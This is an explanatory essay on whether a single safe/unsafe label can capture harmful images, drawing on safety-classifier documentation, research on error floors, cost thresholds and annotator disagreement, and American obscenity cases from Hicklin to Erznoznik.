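# Can harmful visual content be captured by one binary label?

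## What a binary safety label is and where it is used

A binary safety label classifies an image as safe or unsafe, without giving a degree or a reason. Companies that run image generators or host other people's pictures rely on these labels because they handle far more images than their staff could look at. It is less clear whether one label is enough. For example, a guide to breast self-examination might include a photograph of a woman pressing her fingertips beside a bare nipple. A hospital needs that photograph for its health page, but the operator of a game for young children would remove it immediately. Few people would object to either decision, even though both concern the same image.

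The two operators follow different rulebooks, a rulebook being the written standard for what counts as unsafe. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, turned standards of this kind into executable rules for a benchmark, a fixed test set for comparing programs. They describe each picture by a list of facts, such as whether it shows exposed nipples or serves medical education, and a rule then computes the verdict from those facts. Five of their rulebooks for nudity, applied to the self-examination photograph, give these results:

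| Rulebook | When exposed female nipples make an image unsafe | The photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family-safe | Always | Unsafe |
| Lingerie shop | Always | Unsafe |
| General social media | Unless the image is art, or shows a cultural custom or a sport | Unsafe |
| Creative community | Unless the image is art or medical education | Safe |
| Medical reference | Unless the image is medical education | Safe |

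The social media rulebook's English text allows medical and educational content but also forbids exposed female nipples outside art, custom and sport. The code has no medical exception, so it labels the photograph unsafe, but a person working from the English text could defend either label. The photograph is a contested image, meaning one that informed judges or legitimate rulebooks label differently.

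### From picture to score to label

A safety classifier is a program that takes an image, sometimes with text, and outputs a label or a score for harmfulness. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by Google's ShieldGemma Team, documents one that anyone can download. The user supplies an image and one written rule, for instance a ban on explicit sexual acts, and asks whether the image breaks it. Underneath is a language model that also accepts pictures, and like any language model it assigns a probability to each possible next word. The classifier compares only two of them, "Yes" and "No":

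$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

LL is the logarithm of the word's probability. Raising the temperature T makes the scores less extreme, and α moves them towards one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3 produces a score of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

The threshold is the score above which the operator treats an image as unsafe. This picture is labelled unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and safe at 0.8. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (harmless images labelled unsafe) and fewer false negatives (harmful images labelled safe). The ShieldGemma Team's own test on violent images illustrates this trade-off. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found every violation, but about six in ten of the images it flagged were harmless. *ShieldGemma 2*,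 with its threshold tuned, missed about one in ten violations, and about one in five of the images it flagged were harmless.

Moving the threshold changes only how strict a classifier is. Under Song and colleagues' rulebook for the lingerie shop, a product photograph of a sex toy is safe and the self-examination photograph is unsafe. Under the medical rulebook, the reverse is true. The shop and the medical publisher therefore need scores that rank the two photographs in opposite orders, so no choice of thresholds on a single shared scale satisfies both.

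According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation service returns one overall verdict, flagged or not, along with a verdict and a score for each of 13 categories. Only six of those categories cover images. Hate is not one of them, so a hateful image may go unflagged. A "safe" label therefore applies only to the categories the service checks.

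The service's sexual category covers content meant to arouse and excludes sex education and wellness. This definition exempts the self-examination photograph because of its purpose, which a viewer often cannot tell from the picture. Purpose is part of an image's context, which is everything outside the pixels that bears on the judgment. Context also includes the surrounding work, the audience, the place, the date and the consent of the people shown.

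### Filtering, blocking and rewarding

Developers can use a safety label to filter images before training an image generator. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists the removal of "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images" from the training data, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers used for the same purpose. Users never see a false positive at this stage. If a harmless clinical photograph is labeled unsafe, it is removed from the training data, and the generator has one fewer example of what such photographs look like.

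Blocking is the use of binary safety labels that most people will have encountered. OpenAI checks the request and any picture the user uploads, and a monitoring model examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. With the Sunburst version of the generator, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the checks stopped 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the checks missed. For sexual content, 10.4% led to a harmless image, the checks stopped 89.1%, and they missed 0.52%. Since every prompt aimed at a forbidden image, the test cannot measure how many innocent requests the same checks refuse.

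*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of blocking, which is that it leaves the generator unchanged and so gives little protection once people have direct access to the model. This is one reason to use the classifier's output in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a number called the reward for each one, and shifts towards whatever raised the reward.

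In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) trained a generator this way on prompts such as "naked" and "erotic". Part of the reward came from a classifier for sexual images, whose "neutral" score raised the reward and whose "porn" score lowered it. These graded scores carry more information than a strict binary label. Han and Li expected that a safety reward alone might push the generator towards arbitrary pictures, so they added a reward for how closely an automatic caption of the picture, stripped of words such as "breast", matched a fixed description of a clothed person. Neither reward accounts for medical purpose, so together they would favour clothing the patient in the self-examination photograph.

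Other designs rely less on the classifier. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, left the generator unchanged and trained a small separate program to steer it. The penalty in that training combined a nudity detector with OpenAI's moderation service, so a classifier that OpenAI provides for screening content is already used as a training signal. Kumar and colleagues used no safe/unsafe classifier and instead rewarded pictures for their closeness to a text description that they had shifted towards safer wording.

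The effect of a classifier's mistake depends on how the label is used. Wrongly blocking a picture deprives one user of that picture, while a wrong reward during training can affect every picture the generator makes afterwards, because training moves the generator towards whatever the classifier scores well, including pictures it scores wrongly.

### Film boards and obscenity courts

People made similar judgments long before classifiers existed. A film board gives each film a rating, such as PG or 18, that tells cinemas and parents which audience it suits. Some boards can also demand cuts or refuse a film. An obscenity court decides whether sexual material is legally obscene, in which case the state may ban it, and so whether the person who sold or published it committed an offence. The test for obscenity differs by country and period, but courts have often applied community standards, meaning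 what people in a given place and time accept.

Courts and film boards have both had to rule on disputed images, and both left records. A court's finding of obscene or not obscene is as binary as a classifier's output, but the court first hears arguments about purpose and audience, and judges often publish reasons that others can challenge. A film board can give intermediate ratings to works that a binary label could only mark "unsafe". Because boards and courts have sometimes returned to the same work decades later, their records also show drift, meaning change over time in how people judge the same content.

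These analogies are limited. A board rates a whole work for an audience, and a shot that passes inside a two-hour war film might not pass alone. Classifiers mostly get the shot alone. *ShieldGemma 2*, for example, takes single images without the conversation around them, and its scope excludes harm that arises from words printed over a harmless picture. A court decides about punishment, and where the prosecution carries the burden of proof, some material that most people would call harmful goes unpunished by design. An acquittal therefore doesn't settle whether a platform should show the material to a child.

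People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If all of them were harmless and a classifier wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would block 4 million harmless images a week, too many for any panel to hear on appeal. A reward also trains an image model with thousands of verdicts, and no court has trained an artist that way. The old records are good evidence of what a sound judgment has to take into account, but much weaker evidence about error rates or about procedures that a platform could copy.

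### Three claims about one label

"A binary label is enough" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on them differently:

- **(a)** One fixed label per image suffices.
- **(b)** One label per image suffices under a stated rulebook.
- **(c)** One label suffices once the judge has both the rulebook and the context.

Every fixed label applies somebody's rulebook, written or not, so claim (a) is effectively that the choice of rulebook hardly matters. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, 262 of the 265 images are unsafe under some combination of rules and safe under another. But they chose images near the boundaries, so the figure doesn't show how common contested images are in ordinary traffic. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label 62 pairs of images under five rulebooks, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%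 depending on the rulebook. They wrote the most permissive and the strictest rulebooks to be counterintuitive (the strictest forbids any kiss), which widens the range.

Evidence is more telling when it comes from people who were not trying to make rulebooks conflict. The ShieldGemma Team relabelled part of UnsafeBench, a public test set, under Google's own rules, and far fewer images counted as violent or dangerous. Commercial products also differ in what they accept. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's image editor accepted 70.4% of the political pictures labelled unsafe in the test set, while Google's Gemini accepted 34.8%.

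Claim (a) comes closest to the truth for the sexualisation of minors. Song and colleagues wrote seven nudity rulebooks for testing and training, and six of them block it without exception. The medical rulebook exempts medical and educational images because the benchmark's definition includes child nudity, which a medical reference work may have to show.

Claim (b) suits a company with one product and one set of rules. ShieldGemma 2 builds it in through an instruction to follow the rule's wording without adding interpretation. Problems arise when the rule itself has an exception for context. If someone crops the self-examination photograph out of its guide, removes the caption and posts it on a voyeur forum, the pixels and the medical rulebook stay the same, but the reason for the exception is gone. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, AI models judged from each picture whether it served medical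 education, so they had to guess the context. Even with the rules in front of them, people matched the computed labels only 88% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 90% on the other. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, and some from wording as vague as the social media rulebook's.

Claim (c) depends least on the label and most on whoever supplies the information. OpenAI's monitor is a step toward this, since it examines the user's request along with the picture. But a system that has context may still weigh it badly. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* reports tests in which Gemini and OpenAI's editor each accepted safe and unsafe pictures at rates that differed by 13 to 16 percentage points when the editing instruction was neutral. With a harmful instruction, the difference shrank to between 0.2 and 0.4 points, which means the text almost entirely determined the decision,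 whatever the picture showed.

Claim (c) would be weakened if informed people with the same rulebook and context still disagreed, but a badly built system would not refute it. Researchers measure this agreement as inter-rater reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Where these people disagree, any single label contradicts some of them, so even the best classifier will have some error when measured against their judgments.

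## When a single yes-or-no label is enough in theory

The right verdict on an image can depend on facts outside the image, but a fixed label depends on the image alone. In symbols:

$$J(x, c, a, p, t) \in \{0, 1\} \qquad\qquad L(x) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here x is the image, c is its purpose and surroundings, a is the audience, p is the place and t is the date. J is the verdict an informed judge would reach in a particular case, and L is the label a platform stores. A value of 1 means unsafe. For the self-examination photograph, J is 0 on a hospital's health page and 1 in a game for young children, but L has to be the same in both places.

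Let q(x) be the weighted share of legitimate cases in which image x should count as unsafe. Somebody has to decide which cases are legitimate and how much weight each one gets, because mathematics can't justify those choices. Three of the five rulebooks that Song and colleagues wrote make the photograph unsafe, so its q would be 3/5 if all five counted equally. A company that mostly serves hospitals would give the medical rulebook more weight and get a lower q. The strictest rulebook of Piao and colleagues forbids even a picture of a couple embracing, so someone who accepts that rulebook as legitimate gets a higher q for the picture than someone who dismisses it.

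### The error floor

Suppose a platform labels image x safe. The label is wrong in every case where the image should count as unsafe, which is a share q(x). Labelling it unsafe is wrong in the remaining share, 1 − q(x). The better label is therefore wrong in a share equal to the smaller of the two, and averaging over all images gives the lowest error rate that any fixed label can reach:

$$\text{error floor} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{q(x),\, 1 - q(x)\}\big]$$

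Statisticians call this floor the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit the formula to a 1968 work by Cover. A larger model or more training data can't reduce the error below this floor as long as the output depends only on x.

An invented example shows where the errors fall:

| Share of images | q | Better label | Error of that label | Errors per 100 images overall |
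| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.02 | Safe | 2% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.98 | Unsafe | 2% | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.40 | Safe | 40% | 6.0 |

The errors add up to 7.7 per 100 images, so the best possible label is right 92.3% of the time. On the contested images in the bottom row, it is right only 60% of the time, and those images produce more than three quarters of all the errors. The same label would be 98% accurate on a test set without them.

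Context can lower the minimum error. Suppose half the cases of a contested image come from a children's service, where it is unsafe 80% of the time, and half from a medical service, where it is never unsafe. The image is still unsafe in 40% of cases overall. With a separate label for each service, the error is 20% on the children's service and zero on the medical one, or 10% on average, and overall accuracy rises to 96.8%. But context helps only if it changes which label is better. If the image were unsafe 35% of the time on one service and 45% on the other, "safe" would remain the better label on both and the error would stay at 40%.

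Claim (a), that one fixed label suffices, holds for images whose q is already close to 0 or 1. Claim (b) also covers images whose q moves close to 0 or 1 once the operator has chosen a rulebook, and claim (c) adds images whose q does so only when the context is known as well.

For some tasks, the lowest achievable error is almost zero. Ushio and colleagues discuss a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, on which one model misclassifies only 0.05% of the test pictures, so one label per picture is clearly enough for that task.

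Estimating the floor for harmful images is harder, since nobody observes q directly. The usual substitute is the share of raters who vote "unsafe". Ushio and colleagues proved that this method never overestimates the floor on average if raters vote independently, each with probability q of voting "unsafe". With one rater per image, the estimate is always zero because the share can only be 0 or 1. For an image with q = 0.4, three raters give an average estimate of 0.24, although the true floor is 0.4. Datasets with few votes per image therefore make binary labels look better than they are.

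Disagreement can also make the error floor look higher than it is. When researchers collected new votes on CIFAR-10, they showed people shrunken pictures, and the estimated floor was higher than the error rate the model had achieved. Some of the disagreement came from poor picture quality. So although *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports an inter-rater reliability of only 0.24 for judgments of generated images, that number does not convert directly into an error floor.

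### Thresholds from costs

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which few operators would want to do. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a wrongful block) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a miss). Labelling an image unsafe has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_FP, and labelling it safe has an expected cost of qC_FN. The unsafe label is cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,C_{FP} < q\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

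Elkan derived a general version of this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The operator should then block the contested images in the table, even though each is harmless in most cases. Elkan compares this to a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably genuine. If a wrongful block counts as 1 and a miss as 4, blocking the contested images lowers the weighted total of errors from 29.3 to 14.3 per 100 images, while accuracy falls from 92.3% to 89.3%.

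The same label might also serve an archive for adult researchers, where a wrongful block is three times as bad as a miss. The archive's threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. An image with q = 0.4 should be unsafe for the operator with the threshold of 0.2 and safe for the archive, so either label is wrong for one of them. Knowing how the label was produced does not help, because the two thresholds divide images into three groups and one yes-or-no label can separate only two. If the label records whether q exceeds 0.2, the archive cannot distinguish an image at 0.4 from one at 0.98, and if it records whether q exceeds 0.75, the stricter operator cannot distinguish 0.4 from 0.02.

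One label is still enough as long as no image has a q between the lowest and highest thresholds in use. Without the contested 15%, the example meets this condition, and one label serves both operators. This assumes that the operators agree on q and differ only in how bad they consider each kind of error. The lingerie shop and the medical publisher in Song and colleagues' benchmark disagree about what counts as unsafe, so each needs its own q.

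Elkan also worked out how a probability should change when unsafe cases become rarer or more common. In the table, about 32% of all cases are unsafe. Suppose the share drops to 5%, while the mix of images within the safe cases and within the unsafe cases stays the same. The q of an image at 0.4 then falls to about 0.07, below even the stricter threshold. An operator who stored only "unsafe" instead of q can't make this correction and has to judge the image again.

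### A binary action and a binary record

A platform either shows a picture or doesn't, so somebody has to turn q into a yes or a no, but the platform can still keep a fuller record of the evidence and apply the threshold when it acts. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay by a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, makes this point in reply to doctors who defend binary labels because they have to make yes-or-no decisions. It argues that if such a decision is necessary, it should be made at the point of care, where the people involved know the consequences of each choice. A data analyst who decides earlier has to assume that those consequences are the same for every patient. Similarly, a weather forecast gives the chance of rain, and each person then decides whether an umbrella is worth carrying.

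The essay also points out that the best decision is often to get more information first, which applies to images too. Suppose a wrongful block has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4. For an image with q = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 if the platform blocks it and 1.6 if the platform shows it. If a reviewer who can see the context always reaches the right verdict, and each review has a loss of 0.25, then review is better than either option for any q between about 0.06 and 0.75. A stored label of "unsafe" doesn't show which images fall in that range.

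Keeping a probability is useful only if it is accurate, and a classifier's score may not be. The score from *ShieldGemma 2*, for example, reflects how likely a language model is to answer "Yes", which need not equal q. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) notes that learning the true probabilities from examples is impossible in general, but proves that a single predictor can do almost as well, for each cost function in a broad family, as the best rule from a chosen comparison class. The family includes fixed costs for false positives and false negatives, and the operator can choose the costs after training. It is enough for the predictor to be multicalibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. The paper also gives an example in which recalibrating the scores of a classifier trained for one set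 of costs is not enough for another set.

Common ways of testing classifiers can hide this problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from three conferences and found that most tested a system at one fixed threshold or looked only at its highest-scoring items. A good result at one threshold does not show that the scores would work for an operator who weighs false alarms and missed harmful content differently.

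A binary label is enough when one operator uses it for one action and has already decided how to weigh wrongly flagging content against missing harmful content. *Classification vs. Prediction* also accepts forced choices for tasks such as reading printed letters, where there is one right answer and repeated attempts nearly always agree.

### What a majority vote discards

Training labels are often the majority vote of several raters. Suppose each rater votes "unsafe" on an image with probability equal to its q. With a large panel, an image with a q of 0.4 is almost certainly labeled "safe", just like an image with a q of 0.02. Majority voting applies a threshold of 0.5 however serious each kind of error is, and an operator who needs a threshold of 0.2 cannot tell from the label that 40% of raters objected to the first image. Even the full vote share equals q only if the raters' circumstances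 resemble those in which the image will appear.

The outvoted annotators may also share a demographic background. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models of how particular demographic groups label content with a model trained on majority votes. It finds items that some groups consider harmful but that a model trained on the majority would never learn to flag. It proposes adding those groups' distinctive rules to the majority model. Each added rule can only make an item look more unsafe, so this reduces misses but risks more wrongful blocks. Whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

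There is still a case for majority voting. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares models trained on every vote with models trained on the majority verdict. Training on the majority makes a model overconfident. If each rater has a 60% chance of voting "safe", a panel of five returns "safe" 68% of the time, and the model learns a probability closer to 68%. Training on every vote also finds the boundary between the classes more efficiently when the model's assumptions about how raters vote are correct. When those assumptions are wrong, majority voting has the advantage, because extra raters keep improving the majority-trained model but do little for the other. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that all raters are trying to apply the same underlying rule and differ only in how noisily they do it. Contested images violate that assumption, because informed raters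 can be applying different rules correctly.

Even if we keep every vote, we can't tell why people disagreed. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced choice from a format in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Under forced choice, a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible has to pick one, and that pick looks like a firm opinion in the data. The researchers tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for this effect.

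Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved how little anonymous forced choices reveal. Their theorem concerns comparisons between two options, but the algebra is the same for a yes-or-no question about one image. Suppose the votes split evenly. At least three very different situations produce that result:

| Situation | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Raters who would choose "neither" if allowed |
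| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rater is wavering | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly say yes, half firmly say no | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody accepts either answer, so each picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each rater casts one anonymous vote, the data contain only the information in the second column, so collecting more votes cannot distinguish the three cases. Asking the same people twice shows whether they are firmly split, and allowing them to abstain shows whether they reject both answers. Averaging more votes makes sense if raters are wavering, separate labels if they are firmly split, and a request for more context if they reject both answers.

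### When relevant context is hidden

Developers also collect comparisons, in which people choose the better of two outputs. In preference learning, a program turns those choices into a score for each output. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied cases where the choices depend on hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but that the program never receives. Hidden context could include the rater's identity, purpose or location.

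They proved that the standard method then ranks outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For an output a in a set A,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

This is the average probability that people prefer output a to another output. It reflects how often people prefer an output but doesn't directly measure how much that matters to them.

For example, suppose a health page has two versions, one with the self-examination photograph and one with a drawing. Four in five readers slightly prefer the drawing, so the photograph is worth −1 to them relative to the drawing. One in five finds the photograph very useful, worth +10. On average, the photograph is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 more than the drawing. If it were worth only +2 to the minority, the average would be −0.4 and the drawing would be better. In both cases 80% of readers choose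 the drawing, so the comparisons are identical and no program can determine from them which version is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal the ranking by average value. However, the standard method does get the ranking right, under mild conditions, if hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every option.

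The impossibility result does not extend to yes-or-no labels given to each image separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that fitting scores directly to individual ratings recovers the average rating. With enough data, a classifier trained on every individual label could therefore recover q(x). But an average of 0.4 could come from two services at 0.35 and 0.45 or from two at 0 and 0.8. Separate labels would help only in the second case, and the average does not show which case applies.

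One partial solution is to learn a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons of chatbot replies, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the data did not show which criterion each rater had used. They then tested it on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard scorer scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. A scorer that learned a range did so in 32.1% of pairs when it used the average of the range, but in only 13.4% when it used the low end. Its accuracy at recognising helpful replies to ordinary prompts was 66.2% with either the average or the low end, slightly below the standard scorer's 68.2%.

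Hidden context does little damage when everyone shares the relevant judgment and cares about it enough. Lin and Brown (2026) proved this for sequences of actions in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. Suppose personal taste can change the value of each step by at most 1 in either direction. Taste can then change the difference between two ten-step sequences by at most 20. If everyone also penalizes any unsafe step by more than 20, they all rank every safe sequence above every unsafe one, and so does a score learned from their pooled choices.

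Lin and Brown tested this with simulated moving bodies, using data in which one group of users supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. The learned score still favoured safe movement, although it overrated the speed or direction that the larger group liked. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on which actions are unsafe. Nearly everyone agrees that sexualised images of children are harmful, but there is far less agreement about the self-examination photograph.

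## What American obscenity cases show about context and audience

The previous section treated an informed verdict as depending on the image, its purpose and surroundings, the audience, the place and the date. American courts have argued since the nineteenth century about which of these to consider when judging sexual material, but their final ruling is binary: the material is either obscene or not. The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover obscene material, so a state may punish people for selling it. Other sexual material is protected, even if most people find it distasteful.

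### From the worst passage to the whole work

American courts borrowed their first obscenity test, known as the Hicklin test, from the 1868 English case *Regina v. Hicklin*. The case concerned *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet that attacked Catholic confession by describing the sexual questions priests might ask. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether the material tended to "deprave or corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences", and whether such people might get hold of it. *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked*, a study of the case, quotes the wording. About half of the pamphlet was inoffensive argument, and the seller's purpose was religious, but the court still found it obscene.

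In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for mailing an obscene book and obscene advertising, but it rejected the Hicklin test, which judged a work by isolated passages and their effect on the most susceptible people. The Court objected that this test could condemn honest treatments of sex. It said a jury should instead apply the community standards of its own time and ask whether the dominant theme of the whole work appeals to the average person's prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.

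A little notation makes the difference clearer, though no court wrote it this way. Let h(s, i) be the effect of a passage s on a person i, and let τ be the effect that the law tolerates. Roughly, the two tests find a work W obscene when

$$\text{Hicklin: } \max_{s \in W}\,\max_{i}\, h(s, i) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{Roth: } h(W, \bar{\imath}) > \tau$$

where ī is the average person. Under Hicklin, adding pages or readers can only raise the maximum, so a medical encyclopedia is at greater risk than a leaflet containing one of its pages. Under Roth, the other pages can lower the result. A Hicklin prosecutor could hold up the self-examination photograph alone and ask the jury to imagine the most impressionable teenager in town. A Roth jury would have to look at the rest of the guide, which is about finding lumps. This is the whole-work rule, and a classifier that receives only the photograph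 has no way to apply it.

*Roth* did not settle how to recognise prurient appeal. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the manager of an Ohio cinema appealed against his conviction for showing *Les Amants*, a French film with a short love scene. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but no opinion had majority support. Two justices concluded that the Court had to judge such material for itself. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed bans only on hard-core pornography, and wrote that he might never succeed in defining it, "but I know it when I see it". He added that this film did not qualify.

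Many reliable judgments work the way Stewart described, though his remark is often treated as a joke at the law's expense. People recognise faces without being able to state a rule, and a classifier trained on labelled examples does something comparable. But Stewart's test was difficult for others to use, because a cinema manager couldn't consult him before booking a film and a lower court couldn't check whether it had applied the test correctly.

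In 1966, three justices in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, a case about the eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill*, would have added a requirement that the prosecution prove a work was utterly without redeeming social value. Again there was no majority, and from 1967 the justices began reversing convictions without explanation whenever at least five of them, each applying a separate test, found the material protected. They decided 31 cases this way. In the terms of the previous section, this was a majority vote among raters using different rulebooks. Because five justices could reach the same verdict for entirely different reasons, the 31 results gave booksellers no rule for judging other material.

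### The three parts of Miller

The test that courts still use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had mailed unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and the manager's mother opened the envelope. By five votes to four, the Court held that material is obscene only if all three of these conditions are met:

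1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest.
2. The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The table shows how the information available to the judge changed.

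| Test | What the judge examines | Whose reaction counts | Can the work's value save it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hicklin, 1868 | Any passage | The people most open to corruption | Not a separate question |
| Roth, 1957 | The dominant theme of the whole work | The average person | The Court presumed that obscenity has no value |
| Memoirs, 1966 | The whole work | The average person | Yes, unless the work is utterly worthless |
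| Miller, 1973 | The whole work, and within it only sexual conduct defined by state law | The average person | Yes, if the value is serious |

The second condition is the closest to something a program could detect, because a state has to list the conduct in advance. The Court's examples include sexual acts, real or simulated, and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". The third condition protects medical textbooks, which the Court said need graphic pictures. But the context has to be genuine. The Court repeated a remark from an earlier case that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not protect an otherwise obscene book. Similarly, users could deceive an image service that accepts the words "for medical education" in a request as proof of medical purpose.

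In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court limited juries' discretion in applying the second condition. A Georgia jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*. The justices watched the film and unanimously reversed the conviction. It contains nudity and implies sex, but the camera doesn't dwell on the actors' bodies during the sex scenes or show their genitals. The Court held that nudity alone is not enough to make material obscene.

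*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) concerned the third condition. The trial courts had told juries to judge a magazine's value by the standards of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, because its value does not depend on local acceptance. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), by contrast, the Court had treated prurience and offensiveness as questions of fact that a jury decides by its community's standards.

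The *Miller* test therefore combines two kinds of question. A good survey of raters could in principle estimate whether a community finds a picture offensive, but it couldn't settle whether the picture has serious value, since a work can have value that most of the people surveyed don't see. If a training set records only the majority's "unsafe" label, the same poll decides both questions. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the decision in *Pope* but doubted that anyone could apply a "reasonable person" standard to art. He thought it was as useless to litigate about taste as to argue about it.

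### How the seller presented the material

Context can include a work's advertising as well as the rest of its content, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966). Ralph Ginzburg published a magazine, a newsletter and a book that was supposedly of medical and psychiatric interest. The Court considered evidence that he had tried to mail them from towns with suggestive names, and that the advertisements dwelt on the book's sexual imagery. He also sold the book to the general public, not just to doctors who might have had a professional use for it. The Court upheld the convictions, reasoning that in a close case such marketing could settle whether the material was obscene.

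The same book could therefore be lawful in a mailing to psychiatrists and criminal in Ginzburg's mailing. The self-examination photograph posted on a voyeur forum is a similar case, since the picture itself has not changed. One troubling result of the rule was that readers who wanted the book for serious reasons lost a source of it because of how somebody had advertised it to other people. The rule also depends on seeing the marketing, so a juror given only the pages, as a classifier would be, could not have applied it.

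### A nudity detector in Jacksonville

In 1972 the city of Jacksonville, Florida, passed an ordinance about drive-in cinemas, where people watched from their cars and anyone passing could often see the screen. It banned any film that showed a person's naked buttocks or pubic area, or a woman's naked breasts, if the screen was visible from a street or other public place. As a program, the rule would be:

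$$\text{unsafe} = (\text{buttocks} \lor \text{female breasts} \lor \text{pubic area}) \land \text{visible from a public place}$$

The ordinance took account of one piece of context, the visibility of the screen, and otherwise worked like a nudity detector. The city charged Richard Erznoznik, who managed the University Drive-In, with showing *Class of '74* on a screen visible from two streets and a church car park. The film had an R rating, which admitted children only with a parent or guardian. The ordinance required so little information that when the case reached the Supreme Court, the only account of the film in the record was both sides' agreement that it included bare breasts and buttocks.

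In *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance six to three. The city admitted that the ban went far beyond obscenity, but defended it partly as a protection for children. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the ban applied "irrespective of context or pervasiveness." He said it would catch a baby's buttocks, the naked body of a war victim, and scenes from a culture in which people customarily go unclothed, and might also catch a newsreel about the opening of an art exhibition or a shot of bathers on a beach. Almost anyone would call these false positives. Powell noted that material must be erotic in some significant way to be obscene, even for children.

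The city also argued that nudity on a huge screen distracts drivers. For that purpose the rule produced false negatives, because it missed many other scenes, including violent ones, that would distract a driver just as much. Justice William Douglas, agreeing with the majority, called the ordinance overinclusive in some respects and underinclusive in others. Changing the nudity threshold would not have helped, because the amount of skin in a film is a poor measure of how distracting it is.

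Powell was concerned about films that cinemas would never book. A manager could avoid prosecution by fencing off the screen, but in a Missouri case such a fence was estimated to cost about $250,000. It was cheaper to drop every film with a nude scene, including innocent and educational ones. Adults willing to pay to see those films would then lose the chance, even though no censor had reviewed the films.

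Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent contains the best argument for Jacksonville's rule. The majority had said that a nude scene, like a nude picture in a book, is part of a whole work. Burger answered that a passing driver sees only a silent fragment, on a screen that might measure 35 by 70 feet, and can't know whether the scene is educational. *Class of '74* had played in several indoor cinemas in the area, so people who wanted the complete film could find it. Powell replied that the case concerned the rights of the cinema and its paying customers, who did get the whole film.

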